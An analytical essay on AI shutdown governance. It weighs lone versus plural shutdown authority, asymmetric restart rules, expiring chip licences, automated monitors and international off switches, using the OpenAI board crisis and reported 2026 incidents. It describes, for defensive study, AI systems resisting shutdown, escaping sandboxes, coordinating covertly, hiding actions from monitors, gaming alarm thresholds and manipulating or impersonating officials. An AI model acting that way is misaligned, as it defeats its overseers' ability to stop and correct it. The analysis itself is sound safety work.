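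Sutskever's change of mind did not decide the outcome by itself. After Altman and Brockman left the board, four directors remained, and the three who had not publicly changed sides could still outvote him. They had legal authority until they agreed to the deal, but they could not keep the company together because its staff were ready to leave and its main partner was ready to hire them.

Microsoft's offer mattered partly because it made the employees' threat believable. An employee who threatened to resign alone would have risked a job for nothing, but one who signed with 700 colleagues and could expect work at Microsoft risked very little. They also had money at stake. Second Thoughts notes that senior employees were about to receive multi-million dollar payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without Altman.

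Some of the pressure was more personal. In December 2023, Toner said that one of the company's lawyers had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covers an interview the following May in which she gave more of the board's side, saying it had learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. An explanation like this might have won the board some support in November, but by May it was too late.

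Second Thoughts compares the dismissal to shutting down a dangerous AI. The people in charge would again be reluctant to act, they would have to decide in a hurry, and everyone who lost money or convenience would want the decision reversed. The comparison is reasonable, but the dispute does not seem to have been about a dangerous system. The article quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who concluded from interviews with both sides that they were fighting over control, not safety.

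A reader who commented on the article drew the opposite lesson. They thought many people supported the board while assuming that Altman had done something wrong, and turned against it only when no good reason for firing him emerged. If so, a board that shut down a dangerous system and published clear evidence could expect more support, but it would need to have that evidence ready at the start.

A shutdown could also be harder to sustain than a dismissal. ChatGPT kept working throughout the dispute, so OpenAI's customers lost nothing that week. If the board had switched off the models, customers would have joined the staff and investors in demanding a reversal. Staff might also rebuild the system at another company. A commenter in *Why can’t you just turn it off?*, a forum discussion of the episode, accepted that they might but thought having to start again would at least slow them down.

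The number of people with formal authority can be a poor guide to how many people an AI would have to influence. At OpenAI, four directors could order the dismissal, but it would last only if several hundred employees and one large partner accepted it. A misaligned AI that failed to prevent a shutdown order might still hope that employees and partners would get it reversed, especially if it had made itself valuable to them beforehand. But it could not lobby them while it was off. If the shutdown had reached every copy, even an order reversed after five days would give investigators that time to examine the system without its interference.

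## What is gained by putting the decision in a few hands?

A group can leave a dangerous AI running even if the AI has manipulated none of the group's members. Each member may wait for someone else to act, or they may still be arguing when the AI does its damage. Supporters of concentrated authority think one official, or a handful, would be less likely to fail this way.

The case for giving the decision to a few people is strong. AI agents work much faster than committees, and one person can decide in minutes. That person knows that nobody else will do it, and cannot shift the blame to colleagues afterwards. If several firms have to switch off their machines together, one person can give them all the same order at the same time. A small group can also keep a secret more easily, which matters because a misaligned AI that learned of a planned shutdown might use the warning to copy itself elsewhere.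 If everyone who knows the plan independently has a 3% chance of giving it away, three people have a 91% chance of keeping it secret, but fifty have only a 22% chance.

These advantages matter because a lone holder who has not been captured still has to act in time, but they do not make that holder harder to capture.

### Somebody with enough to lose

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to provide something that would benefit every member. A flood wall protects even the neighbours who paid nothing towards it, so each would rather somebody else paid. Olson noticed an exception in what he called a privileged group, where at least one member gains so much from the shared good that paying for all of it alone is still worthwhile.

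Suppose shutting down an AI would prevent losses of 100, but whoever orders the shutdown would lose 10 through missed revenue and blame. If one company would suffer 60 of those losses, it gains 50 by acting, even without help. If the losses would fall equally on a hundred companies, each would lose 10 by acting and avoid a loss of only 1, so none of them acts. Olson thought that large groups like this would act only if members were separately rewarded for helping or punished for not helping.

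His argument supports concentrated authority only indirectly. A group is privileged because one member has a large stake, and an official can have sole authority without one. The chief executive of a company that sells the AI may even have a stake in keeping it on. Naming one official in law gives that person some stake, because they can expect to be blamed for a disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on every consequential decision, partly so that responsibility is not spread across a committee. But an official who also expects blame for a false stop may still prefer to wait.

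The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave the waiting problem an exact form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Any one of n people can prevent a harm that would cost each of them b, but the person who acts pays c. Waiting costs nothing unless everyone else waits too. If they all reason alike, each waits with a probability w that makes acting and waiting equally costly on average:

c = b × wⁿ⁻¹

Adding people who could act makes it less likely that anyone will. With c at 1 and b at 10, a lone holder always acts. With two holders, each waits 10% of the time, so both wait 1% of the time. With five, each waits 56% of the time, and nobody acts 5.6% of the time. With a hundred, nobody acts 9.8% of the time.

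The earlier arithmetic left this out because it assumed that every holder the AI failed to capture would order the shutdown. When the AI had a 20% chance of capturing each holder, a lone holder missed 20% of necessary stops, and five who could each act alone missed 0.03%. If the five also wait for one another as Diekmann describes, they miss 5.6%, which is still much better than one person. But if ordering a shutdown is half as bad for a holder as the harm would be, the five miss 42%, while the lone holder still misses 20%. One person does better than five once ordering a shutdown is more than about 28% as bad for a holder as the harm.

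An AI could therefore keep the five from shutting it down without gaining control of any of them, by making a shutdown look expensive or the danger look modest. A lone holder would still shut it down unless the cost appeared to exceed the entire harm. This advantage of concentrating authority is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous.

The people in Diekmann's model cannot talk to each other, though, and care only about their own interests. Real bystanders often do better. The riders on the Boston escalator left a man trapped for more than twenty minutes. Perez reports that after he died, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One quick rescue does not prove that the campaign worked. But Perez also cites a study of security footage in which at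 least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so the first case may have been unusual.

### One order, several machines

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that shared goods also differ in how people's efforts combine. On a low island where each family maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the worst effort. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. When several batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, a single hit saves the city, so only the best effort counts and the defence is a best-shot good.

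Deciding on a shutdown is a best-shot good if an order from any holder of shutdown authority binds everyone, because one sound judgement is enough. Carrying it out is a weakest-link good if several firms are running copies of the system, because the AI survives if any firm leaves its copy on. If each of five firms independently has a 90% chance of halting its copy in time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. If a binding order raised each firm's chance to 99%, they would all succeed 95% of the time.

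The number of links depends on the system. A model that runs only on its developer's servers has one main link. If somebody has stolen or published the weights, every machine that holds them is a link, and officials are unlikely to know where all those machines are.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than best-shot ones. A missile crew can hope that another battery will hit the target, but a family that lets its own part of the flood wall crumble will be flooded. Firms may therefore be fairly willing to halt their machines if each expects the rest to do the same. If halting costs a firm 10 and brings it 50 when all five firms halt, it should halt only if the chance that the other four all will is above 20%. If those four decide independently, each has to be about 67% likely to halt. An official whose order binds all five can give them that confidence, which nobody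 could do for the companies that fought the Conficker worm.

Perez doubts that a single authority would make a shutdown easy. The authority would need working communications with every site, a safe order for halting them, and a way to check that each one had stopped. He thinks coordination would be even harder if the power were divided among agencies, with one supervising model developers and another supervising computing firms.

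The order in which parts of a system are shut down can matter a great deal. On the night of 5 July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. Air brakes also held the train, but only while a locomotive was running to supply them with air. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. The firefighters had a good reason to stop the engine, but nobody present understood that the air brakes depended on it. One official in charge of an AI shutdown would avoid this mistake only if the people who understood the whole system could reach that official in time.

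Railways moved some authority away from passengers for a similar reason. Perez explains that on current carriages, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get out safely. This prevents dangerous stops but can leave passengers unsure that anyone has heard them. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

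### Each consent protects a running AI

The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player in *Veto Players* (2002) as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player makes change harder unless the new one would accept every change the others accept.

Suppose three officials must all consent to a shutdown. One would agree once she put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, another at 10% and the third at 30%. If they share the same estimate, the AI runs until that estimate reaches 30%. Adding a fourth official who would agree at 20% leaves this threshold unchanged, but adding one who insists on 60% doubles it. When the AI runs by default, requiring another signature can therefore make a shutdown harder but never easier, even though it may look like a neutral precaution.

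When the default is to stop, veto players protect people instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that before a rocket launch, the controllers ask every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. Every station is a veto player, but the status quo its veto preserves is a rocket on the ground.

Tsebelis also argues that civil servants and judges gain freedom when veto players cannot agree, since nobody can get the consent needed to overrule them. With AI, the developer would gain that freedom, because it would keep making the daily decisions about what the system did while officials disagreed about a shutdown.

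Under American law, some regulators need more people's agreement than others to order a shutdown. According to Perez, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the labor secretary must first ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, if a lawsuit is impracticable. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a whole class of aircraft immediately, but it was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Requiring fewer people to agree makes a quick stop possible, but those with the power to order it must still decide to do so.

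### Nineteen days in June

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 is the clearest case of a few officials quickly stopping an advanced AI model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the national security concern. Perez cites a press report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer and left its other models running.

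The officials' directive covered only foreign nationals (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign.

The company's concentrated control mattered as much as the government's. Anthropic controlled access to both models and could cut everyone off at once. If it had published the weights, the same letter would have achieved very little. The government also had not planned who should decide. A week earlier, an executive order had given AI security tasks to several senior officials, and Perez finds that none of them was involved in the June stop.

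Nobody outside the government can tell whether this was a false stop without seeing the government's evidence. If it was, hundreds of millions of users lost a service for up to 19 days for little reason. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies that were using it to find weaknesses before attackers did, so a false stop could leave some people less safe.

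The restart took longer and involved more checking. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and it validated Anthropic's fix before Fable 5 returned worldwide. Perez notes that current AI laws have almost no provisions for this kind of staged reopening.

In a real emergency, it is probably right to shut the system down on limited evidence and check afterwards, and this is much easier when few people have to agree. It does depend on those few people initiating the shutdown.

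### OpenAI and its own agents

The Hugging Face break-in in July supports concentration much less. OpenAI had authority over the agents involved throughout and needed no outsider's consent to stop them. Perez reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not understand the traffic its engineers had seen in May.

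In 2014, control-room staff at DuPont's La Porte chemical plant saw high-pressure alarms and attributed them to a familiar fault with condensed water. The cause was a toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, and its release killed four workers. Giving one person sole authority would not have helped at La Porte or at OpenAI unless that person had also been better at interpreting the signs.

If OpenAI, the agents' owner, had been the only one able to act, the attack could have lasted at least four more days, because OpenAI took that long to trace the agents after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. Even OpenAI then had trouble containing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

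OpenAI has since tried to make its own decisions faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and that they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after studying the attack. By Anthropic's own figures, its monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An official's ability to act within a minute doesn't help when monitoring misses the attack.

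OpenAI's executives have been able to act quickly when they have seen a danger, without needing a vote in Congress or agreement from the company's rivals. In August the company announced a two-week pause in one kind of training. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same month, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

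OpenAI could restart training just as freely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

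The same few people therefore decided when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again. This saved time, and the pause seems to have led to real improvements. But if a misaligned AI had manipulated those people after the pause began, it could have got them to restart training within weeks, before anyone outside knew there was a decision to question.

### Who stopped 241 systems

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database covers many more cases, 1,213 incidents in all. About 80% ended without a stop, and Perez recorded who or what stopped the other 241.

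| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private institution's decision, such as a developer's withdrawal | 76 | 32% |
| An agency or executive order | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider's cut-off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Most of these institutions could act without asking the others. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after it began posting racist messages. In 2021 a California agency suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. These cases are decent evidence against requiring several institutions to agree before a system can be stopped.

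Agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made 133 of the stops, or 55%. Many of those systems might have kept running if the law had left every decision to the company that built or used them. The record fits better with an arrangement in which several institutions can each stop a system alone than with one in which a single official decides for everyone.

People who had the power to stop a system often did not use it. They stopped the system in 241 cases and left an available stop unused in 340, so they used the power about two times in five. The figures do not distinguish lone holders from groups, so they cannot show which was more likely to act.

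These figures are also rough. The two language models that sorted the incidents initially agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases, and Perez then resolved the disagreements. Successful stops that prevented any harm are less likely to reach the database, which makes the record look worse than it should. It is mildly encouraging that 32% of the incidents involving highly autonomous systems ended in a stop, compared with 18% for the least autonomous. Perez treats this result cautiously because the models agreed less often about how autonomous a system was.

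Pilots offer better evidence on whether clear authority leads people to act. A crew is supposed to abandon an unstable approach, for instance one that is too fast or too high, and go around for another attempt. The crew needs nobody's permission, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Most crews carried on even though they had nobody else to wait for, whereas each of the riders in Boston could suppose that somebody else would press the button.

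Most of those landings presumably ended safely, so pilots would learn that continuing usually works. Someone with shutdown authority who had let several warnings about an AI pass without harm might learn the same lesson. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard for pilots to ignore, and has left the decision with the crew.

### A power that politicians could misuse

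Many people who oppose a concentrated stop power worry about politicians rather than misaligned AI. An official who could switch off any large AI system might use the power to punish a company that quarrelled with the president, or to silence a chatbot that criticised the government. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls a government kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He thinks the bill is far more likely to cause misuse or unforeseen problems than to stop the next cyber intrusion.

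Thierer also worries that companies might do only what the government required and stop competing on safety, and that American rules would burden American developers without binding Chinese ones. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies. Its backers abandoned it partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

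The danger of misuse is real, particularly because the AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control so broadly. But the June order weakens the argument that Congress can avoid this danger by not passing a law. Officials already had a way to take a leading model offline, and they used it through an unpublished directive without stating its legal basis. Anthropic objected to how they did it, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". However, a new law would have to replace such improvised orders, or officials could choose whichever power had fewer requirements.

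Perez wants emergency orders to give reasons, identify the activity to be stopped, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. Perez also wants the orders to state the conditions for restarting, and the people affected to have prompt access to review. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for review, but sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. Perez's limits would make a politically motivated shutdown harder to sustain and would not slow a necessary one.

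Courts may offer less protection than they appear to. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the ban, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued a new one that did much the same thing. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the first ban. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An official could similarly keep an AI system off by replacing a blocked order with a new one, and the company might not recover even if it eventually won in court.

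Supporters can reply that these losses are much smaller than those from a misaligned AI that nobody stopped. That is persuasive when the danger is a catastrophe, but a government could use the same argument to justify almost any shutdown. An official with sole authority might also misuse it by doing nothing, such as by leaving a dangerous system running because its developer was a political ally.

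A misaligned AI could benefit from the stop power as well. It might persuade an official to shut down the system monitoring it, or a rival model that had exposed it, and the official would see this as caution. It might also try to send a false order. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A misaligned AI would have good reason to impersonate an official with authority over every large model, and a company with 90 minutes to comply would have little time to check that the order was real.

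## Which arrangements keep the speed and lower the exposure?

If any one of several people can stop an AI, the arrangement keeps most of the speed of a lone decision-maker, and the AI has to capture all of them to prevent a stop. But false stops become common, and a colleague may switch the system back on an hour later. Designers have tried to fix these problems by changing what happens after a stop, making permission expire, letting machines give the order, and protecting the people who give it.

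### One person to stop, several to restart

On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that nobody may punish a worker for doing so. A "no-go" from any station also holds a rocket launch. An asymmetric rule for AI would let any one holder of shutdown authority stop a system but require several to agree before restarting it.

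Such a rule reverses the default once somebody uses it. Before the stop, hesitation keeps the AI running. Afterwards, hesitation keeps it off.

How well this works depends on how many people must agree to the restart. The table uses the same five holders as before. The AI captures each holder with probability p, and captured holders vote to restart. When the system is safe, each holder has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting to keep it off.

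| Holders who must agree to restart | Dangerous system restarts, p = 0.2 | Dangerous system restarts, p = 0.7 | Safe system stays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 67% | 99.8% | under 0.01% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 53% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.03% | 17% | 23% |

The AI can still try to manipulate the restart decision. If a majority can restart the system, the AI runs as often as it would if stopping it had required a majority, and the holders gain only time. Requiring four of the five holders to approve a restart keeps much more of the benefit, but it leaves a safe system off about 2% of the time.

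Time before a restart is still useful, because an AI that is off cannot talk to anyone. If that reduced its chance of capturing each holder from 0.7 to 0.3, the chance of a majority restart would fall from 84% to 16%. The drop may be smaller, because the AI could have left copies running elsewhere, and its developer would be losing money and complaining about it.

Repeated votes are a bigger problem. With p at 0.2, each majority vote has a 5.8% chance of wrongly restarting a dangerous system. If the holders voted every week and the votes were independent, the system would have a 51% chance of being back on after twelve weeks. Holders should therefore vote again only when there is something new to consider, such as a repair that outsiders have tested.

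False stops would also remain frequent, with a 23% chance per review, although colleagues would quickly reverse most of them. Such stops are tolerable for a car factory or a rocket on its pad, but less so for an AI that helps run a hospital, where even a short interruption could hurt someone.

### Permission that expires

An engineer can break a rule about restarting by simply restarting the system. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that would make this much harder, because they stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control something the chip cannot do without, such as routing data. Renewal has four steps:

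1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key, which creates a licence that works only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations fail.

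To run the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The permission has to expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions a milder version, in which a chip whose permission has expired would run at reduced capacity.

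Petrie suggests that domestic regulators or countries that have signed an agreement could grant the licences, but leaves the question open. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar "pause button" that would need a central authority. If that authority were one office, the AI would again have a single target.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, suggests in *d/acc* (2025) that industrial AI hardware should run only if three major international bodies all sign a permission every week, and that at least one of them should have no military ties. If an AI had an independent 20% chance of capturing each body, it would capture all three 0.8% of the time.

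But that figure assumes that the bodies think about the question every week. After a year without trouble, signing would probably be a job for a junior official or a computer script. If a body that the AI had not captured looked hard at the evidence only one week in ten, it would refuse just 8% of the time. All three would then sign a permission they should have refused in

0.92³ = 78%

of weeks, and the AI would hardly need to capture anyone. If each week were independent, somebody would still refuse within about a month on average. In practice, a body that signed last week will probably sign this week too, so a system meant to stop by default could end up running by default.

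Accidental stops would push in the same direction. Suppose each body failed to sign on time in one week out of a thousand, perhaps because of a strike or a cyberattack. The world's industrial AI would then have about a 14% chance of stopping by mistake each year. Giving chips some permission in reserve would lower that risk, but it would also delay a deliberate shutdown. Petrie suggests licences that last for days in case a network fails, and the earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes that a chip should ideally be able to store several. A chip with four unused one-week licences could run for about a month after the authoriser refused a fifth.

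Buterin wants every signature to cover all the hardware or none, so that a government could not easily exempt its own military. A serious drawback is that the three bodies could not stop one dangerous system without stopping everybody else's. They would probably want overwhelming evidence before refusing to sign, and a misaligned AI would benefit from their caution. Petrie's licences could in principle be refused for one data centre and renewed for the next, which makes a stop less disruptive but exemptions easier.

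An AI might target the keys instead of the officials. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key.

None of these arrangements is ready to use. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) put controls built into chips in their lowest category of readiness, which means that no working prototypes exist. They see no technical obstacle to controls at the level of a whole data centre. A government that needed to act quickly could therefore require data centres to switch off their AI chips unless it renewed a permit, but this would miss any chips it did not know about. Buterin calls his own proposal a stopgap, because he expects that whatever needs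 a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

### A stop at every site

Perez proposes "plural interruptibility", under which the law would require a working stop mechanism at every point where someone can halt an AI agent, from the model to the power supply. The law would also create an emergency authority over infrastructure firms, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not cover.

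Having several ways to stop each copy of an agent helps most when there are many copies. Each copy needs a model, a program and electricity, so in the simplest case cutting off any one of these stops it. If each method works 80% of the time, independently, all three fail 0.8% of the time. Five copies would all stop 33% of the time with one method per copy, and 96% of the time with three. The real figure for three methods would be lower, because the program might switch to another model and one firm might control two of the methods.

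Plural interruptibility makes it harder for the AI to prevent a shutdown decision only if the firms may act on their own judgement, as Hugging Face did, without waiting for one official's order. But a cloud company can rarely tell what a customer's agent is doing, and a power company knows even less. Perez would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence, but the firms would also need timely warnings.

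They would also need to know that an order was real. A digital signature, which proves that the holder of a secret key approved a message, would have protected the agent that handed its privileges to a stranger with a changed display name. A signature cannot show whether the AI misled the person who signed, and it does nothing against an AI that persuades an official not to sign. If a firm required three signatures before it obeyed a stop order, any one of the three signers could block the shutdown, so one signature should be enough to stop a system and several should be required to restart it.

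Maintaining and testing all these stops would be expensive, and a hacker could misuse any of them. Perez also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including fallbacks that do not depend on AI. These safeguards might protect the decision as much as the stops do. Holders are less likely to wait for one another when ordering a shutdown has few consequences for them, and an official will find it much easier to switch off an AI if the hospitals that use it can manage without it for a week.

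### Shutdown without a decision

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that people wrote the rule while everyone was calm so that nobody would have to make the decision under stress. With a rule like that, an AI would have no decision-maker to flatter or frighten at that moment.

OpenAI wants something similar for its agents. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the company was building automated shutdown, and *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) quotes its goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

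For now, people are still involved, since staff have 30 minutes to identify a false alarm before they must pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

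This improves on most of the arrangements in earlier sections because doubt leads to a pause. An AI that wanted to keep running would have to give the staff convincing proof of a false alarm within half an hour, whereas under most of the earlier arrangements it only has to make somebody hesitate. But an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and staff facing a deadline at three in the morning may accept weaker proof than they should.

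Full automation would remove those staff from the shutdown decision, but others could still weaken the trigger. Engineers choose what counts as severe, decide how suspicious an action must be to set off the alarm, and label old alerts as true or false to train the monitor. An AI could manipulate these engineers months in advance, and none of them would think they were deciding whether to leave a dangerous system on. Raising an alarm threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 looks like routine maintenance, and an AI agent may well have written the change. It would be sensible to require as many approvals for loosening a trigger as for restarting a system.

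False alarms would give the engineers legitimate reasons to loosen the monitor. Suppose it checks 10,000 runs a day, of which one is dangerous. If it catches dangerous runs 90% of the time and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, it will raise about ten false alarms a day, and about 92% of its alarms will be false. Ending ten harmless test runs a day would disrupt little work, but if each alarm shut down an entire model, the company would soon adjust the monitor or switch it off. A misaligned AI could speed this up by setting off false alarms on purpose.

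Automatic triggers therefore suit small stops best, such as ending one run or suspending one account, while people decide about larger ones. They are also more reliable when the signal needs little interpretation. OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires. Such a tripwire could be a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it would be a clear sign of trouble. But a careful AI might recognise the trap, and an automatic shutdown cannot respond to anything its monitor misses. People should keep the power to stop a system that has set off no alarm, since Anthropic's monitoring missed half of a set of simulated attacks every time.

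### Evidence that the AI cannot edit

When one false report can mislead every holder, adding a second source of evidence helps much more than adding holders. If each source independently had a 10% chance of being misleading, and either could alert the holders, both would fail only 1% of the time, so five holders who could each act alone would miss about 1% of necessary shutdowns instead of 10%.

It is hard to make an outside review independent when the developer controls the evidence. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what its agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although its engineers had noticed unauthorised traffic in May. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, noted in a letter to the company that METR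 still listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. He also complained that OpenAI had not given members of Congress information they had requested. The Next Web adds that the company did not provide its logs.

Narrowing the review may have been reasonable, since it let the outside evaluators publish a 91-page analysis within weeks. But to be a good second source of information for someone with shutdown authority, evaluators would need to choose which dates and systems they examine, and their access could not depend on the developer's goodwill.

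Investigators would also need records that no AI system can change. Network equipment outside the agents' reach could save a copy of every connection in storage where nobody can alter or delete entries. The agent that rewrote its own history in AISI's test could not have changed that copy. Reading all the records would be difficult. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so investigators would probably need an AI to search them, preferably one from another developer.

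People could check that search by reading a random sample of records themselves. If one record in 100 showed misconduct, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such record. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be 3%. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated misconduct but will usually miss a single decisive act.

Rotating shutdown authority among several people would limit how long capture lasts. If the AI has captured one permanent holder, it can run until that person leaves. If a different person takes over each week and the AI has a 20% chance of capturing each one, its chance of capturing three in a row is 0.8%, so capture would probably delay a shutdown by only a week or two. That might still be long enough for a very capable AI to escape. New holders would also know less about the system and rely more on their briefings, so rotation would help little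 if the same assistant wrote the briefing every week.

Rehearsals would show whether any of these arrangements work. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outsiders to observe such tests. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, and think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A good rehearsal would include a false report and a persuasive adviser as well as a technical test of the switch. Some rehearsals should be unannounced, because an AI that could watch every drill would learn how people planned to stop it.

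### Should the public know who decides?

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have a named person who publicly owns it. Before the decision takes effect, a written record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. A supervisor outside the company would read the full record. The public would see a summary that names the owner and anyone who overrode a warning.

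This could make delay less attractive. An official who ignores a warning today may leave no trace, but under this arrangement they would have to answer it in writing. Reviewers would judge whether the owner had disclosed the evidence and answered the critics, as well as how things turned out. If reviewers judged only the outcome, Rosenbacke and colleagues warn, officials might behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. With the broader review, an owner who shut down a safe system for good reasons could defend the decision.

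An AI that works inside the company may read the email, schedule the meetings and draft the documents, so it can probably identify who decides better than most employees can. Publishing the official's name would therefore do less to show it whom to flatter, deceive or threaten. The name would be more useful to an outside AI, such as a stolen copy, and to human blackmailers. Secrecy would also make the official's family less likely to become targets.

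Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that only the supervisor would know who had objected, so that junior staff could object without being punished. Shutdown authority could work similarly. One public owner would answer for leaving the system on, while several other people, known only to the supervisor, could each order a shutdown. If the AI manipulated the public owner, any of the others could still order it shut down. But the supervisor's list would become an attractive target, and the public could not blame an unnamed person who had failed to act.

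### Who would hold an international off switch?

A country that shut down its own dangerous AI might still be in danger from another country's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group where Barnett and his co-authors work, therefore wants an international off switch. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research describes this as the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI anywhere and to verify that nobody is secretly developing more. MIRI would then probably want it used to halt development of the most advanced systems for a long time, while allowing narrower ones for work such as medicine.

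MIRI does not name anyone who would hold the switch. It refers to "humanity" and "the international community", neither of which is a body that can give an order. In a footnote, it accepts that coordination gives fewer parties control over AI's future, but argues that the risk of dictatorship would be relatively low if countries built the switch together. This argument addresses the fear of a human tyrant but not the possibility that an AI captures one of those few parties.

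Treating each government as one holder that an AI captures with a 20% probability gives a rough idea of the options:

- **The United States and China must both agree to a stop:** the AI needs to capture only one of them, so they miss 36% of necessary stops.
- **Either can stop everyone's AI:** they miss only 4%, but each would fear that the other might use the power to get ahead.
- **All five permanent members of the UN Security Council must agree:** they miss 67%.

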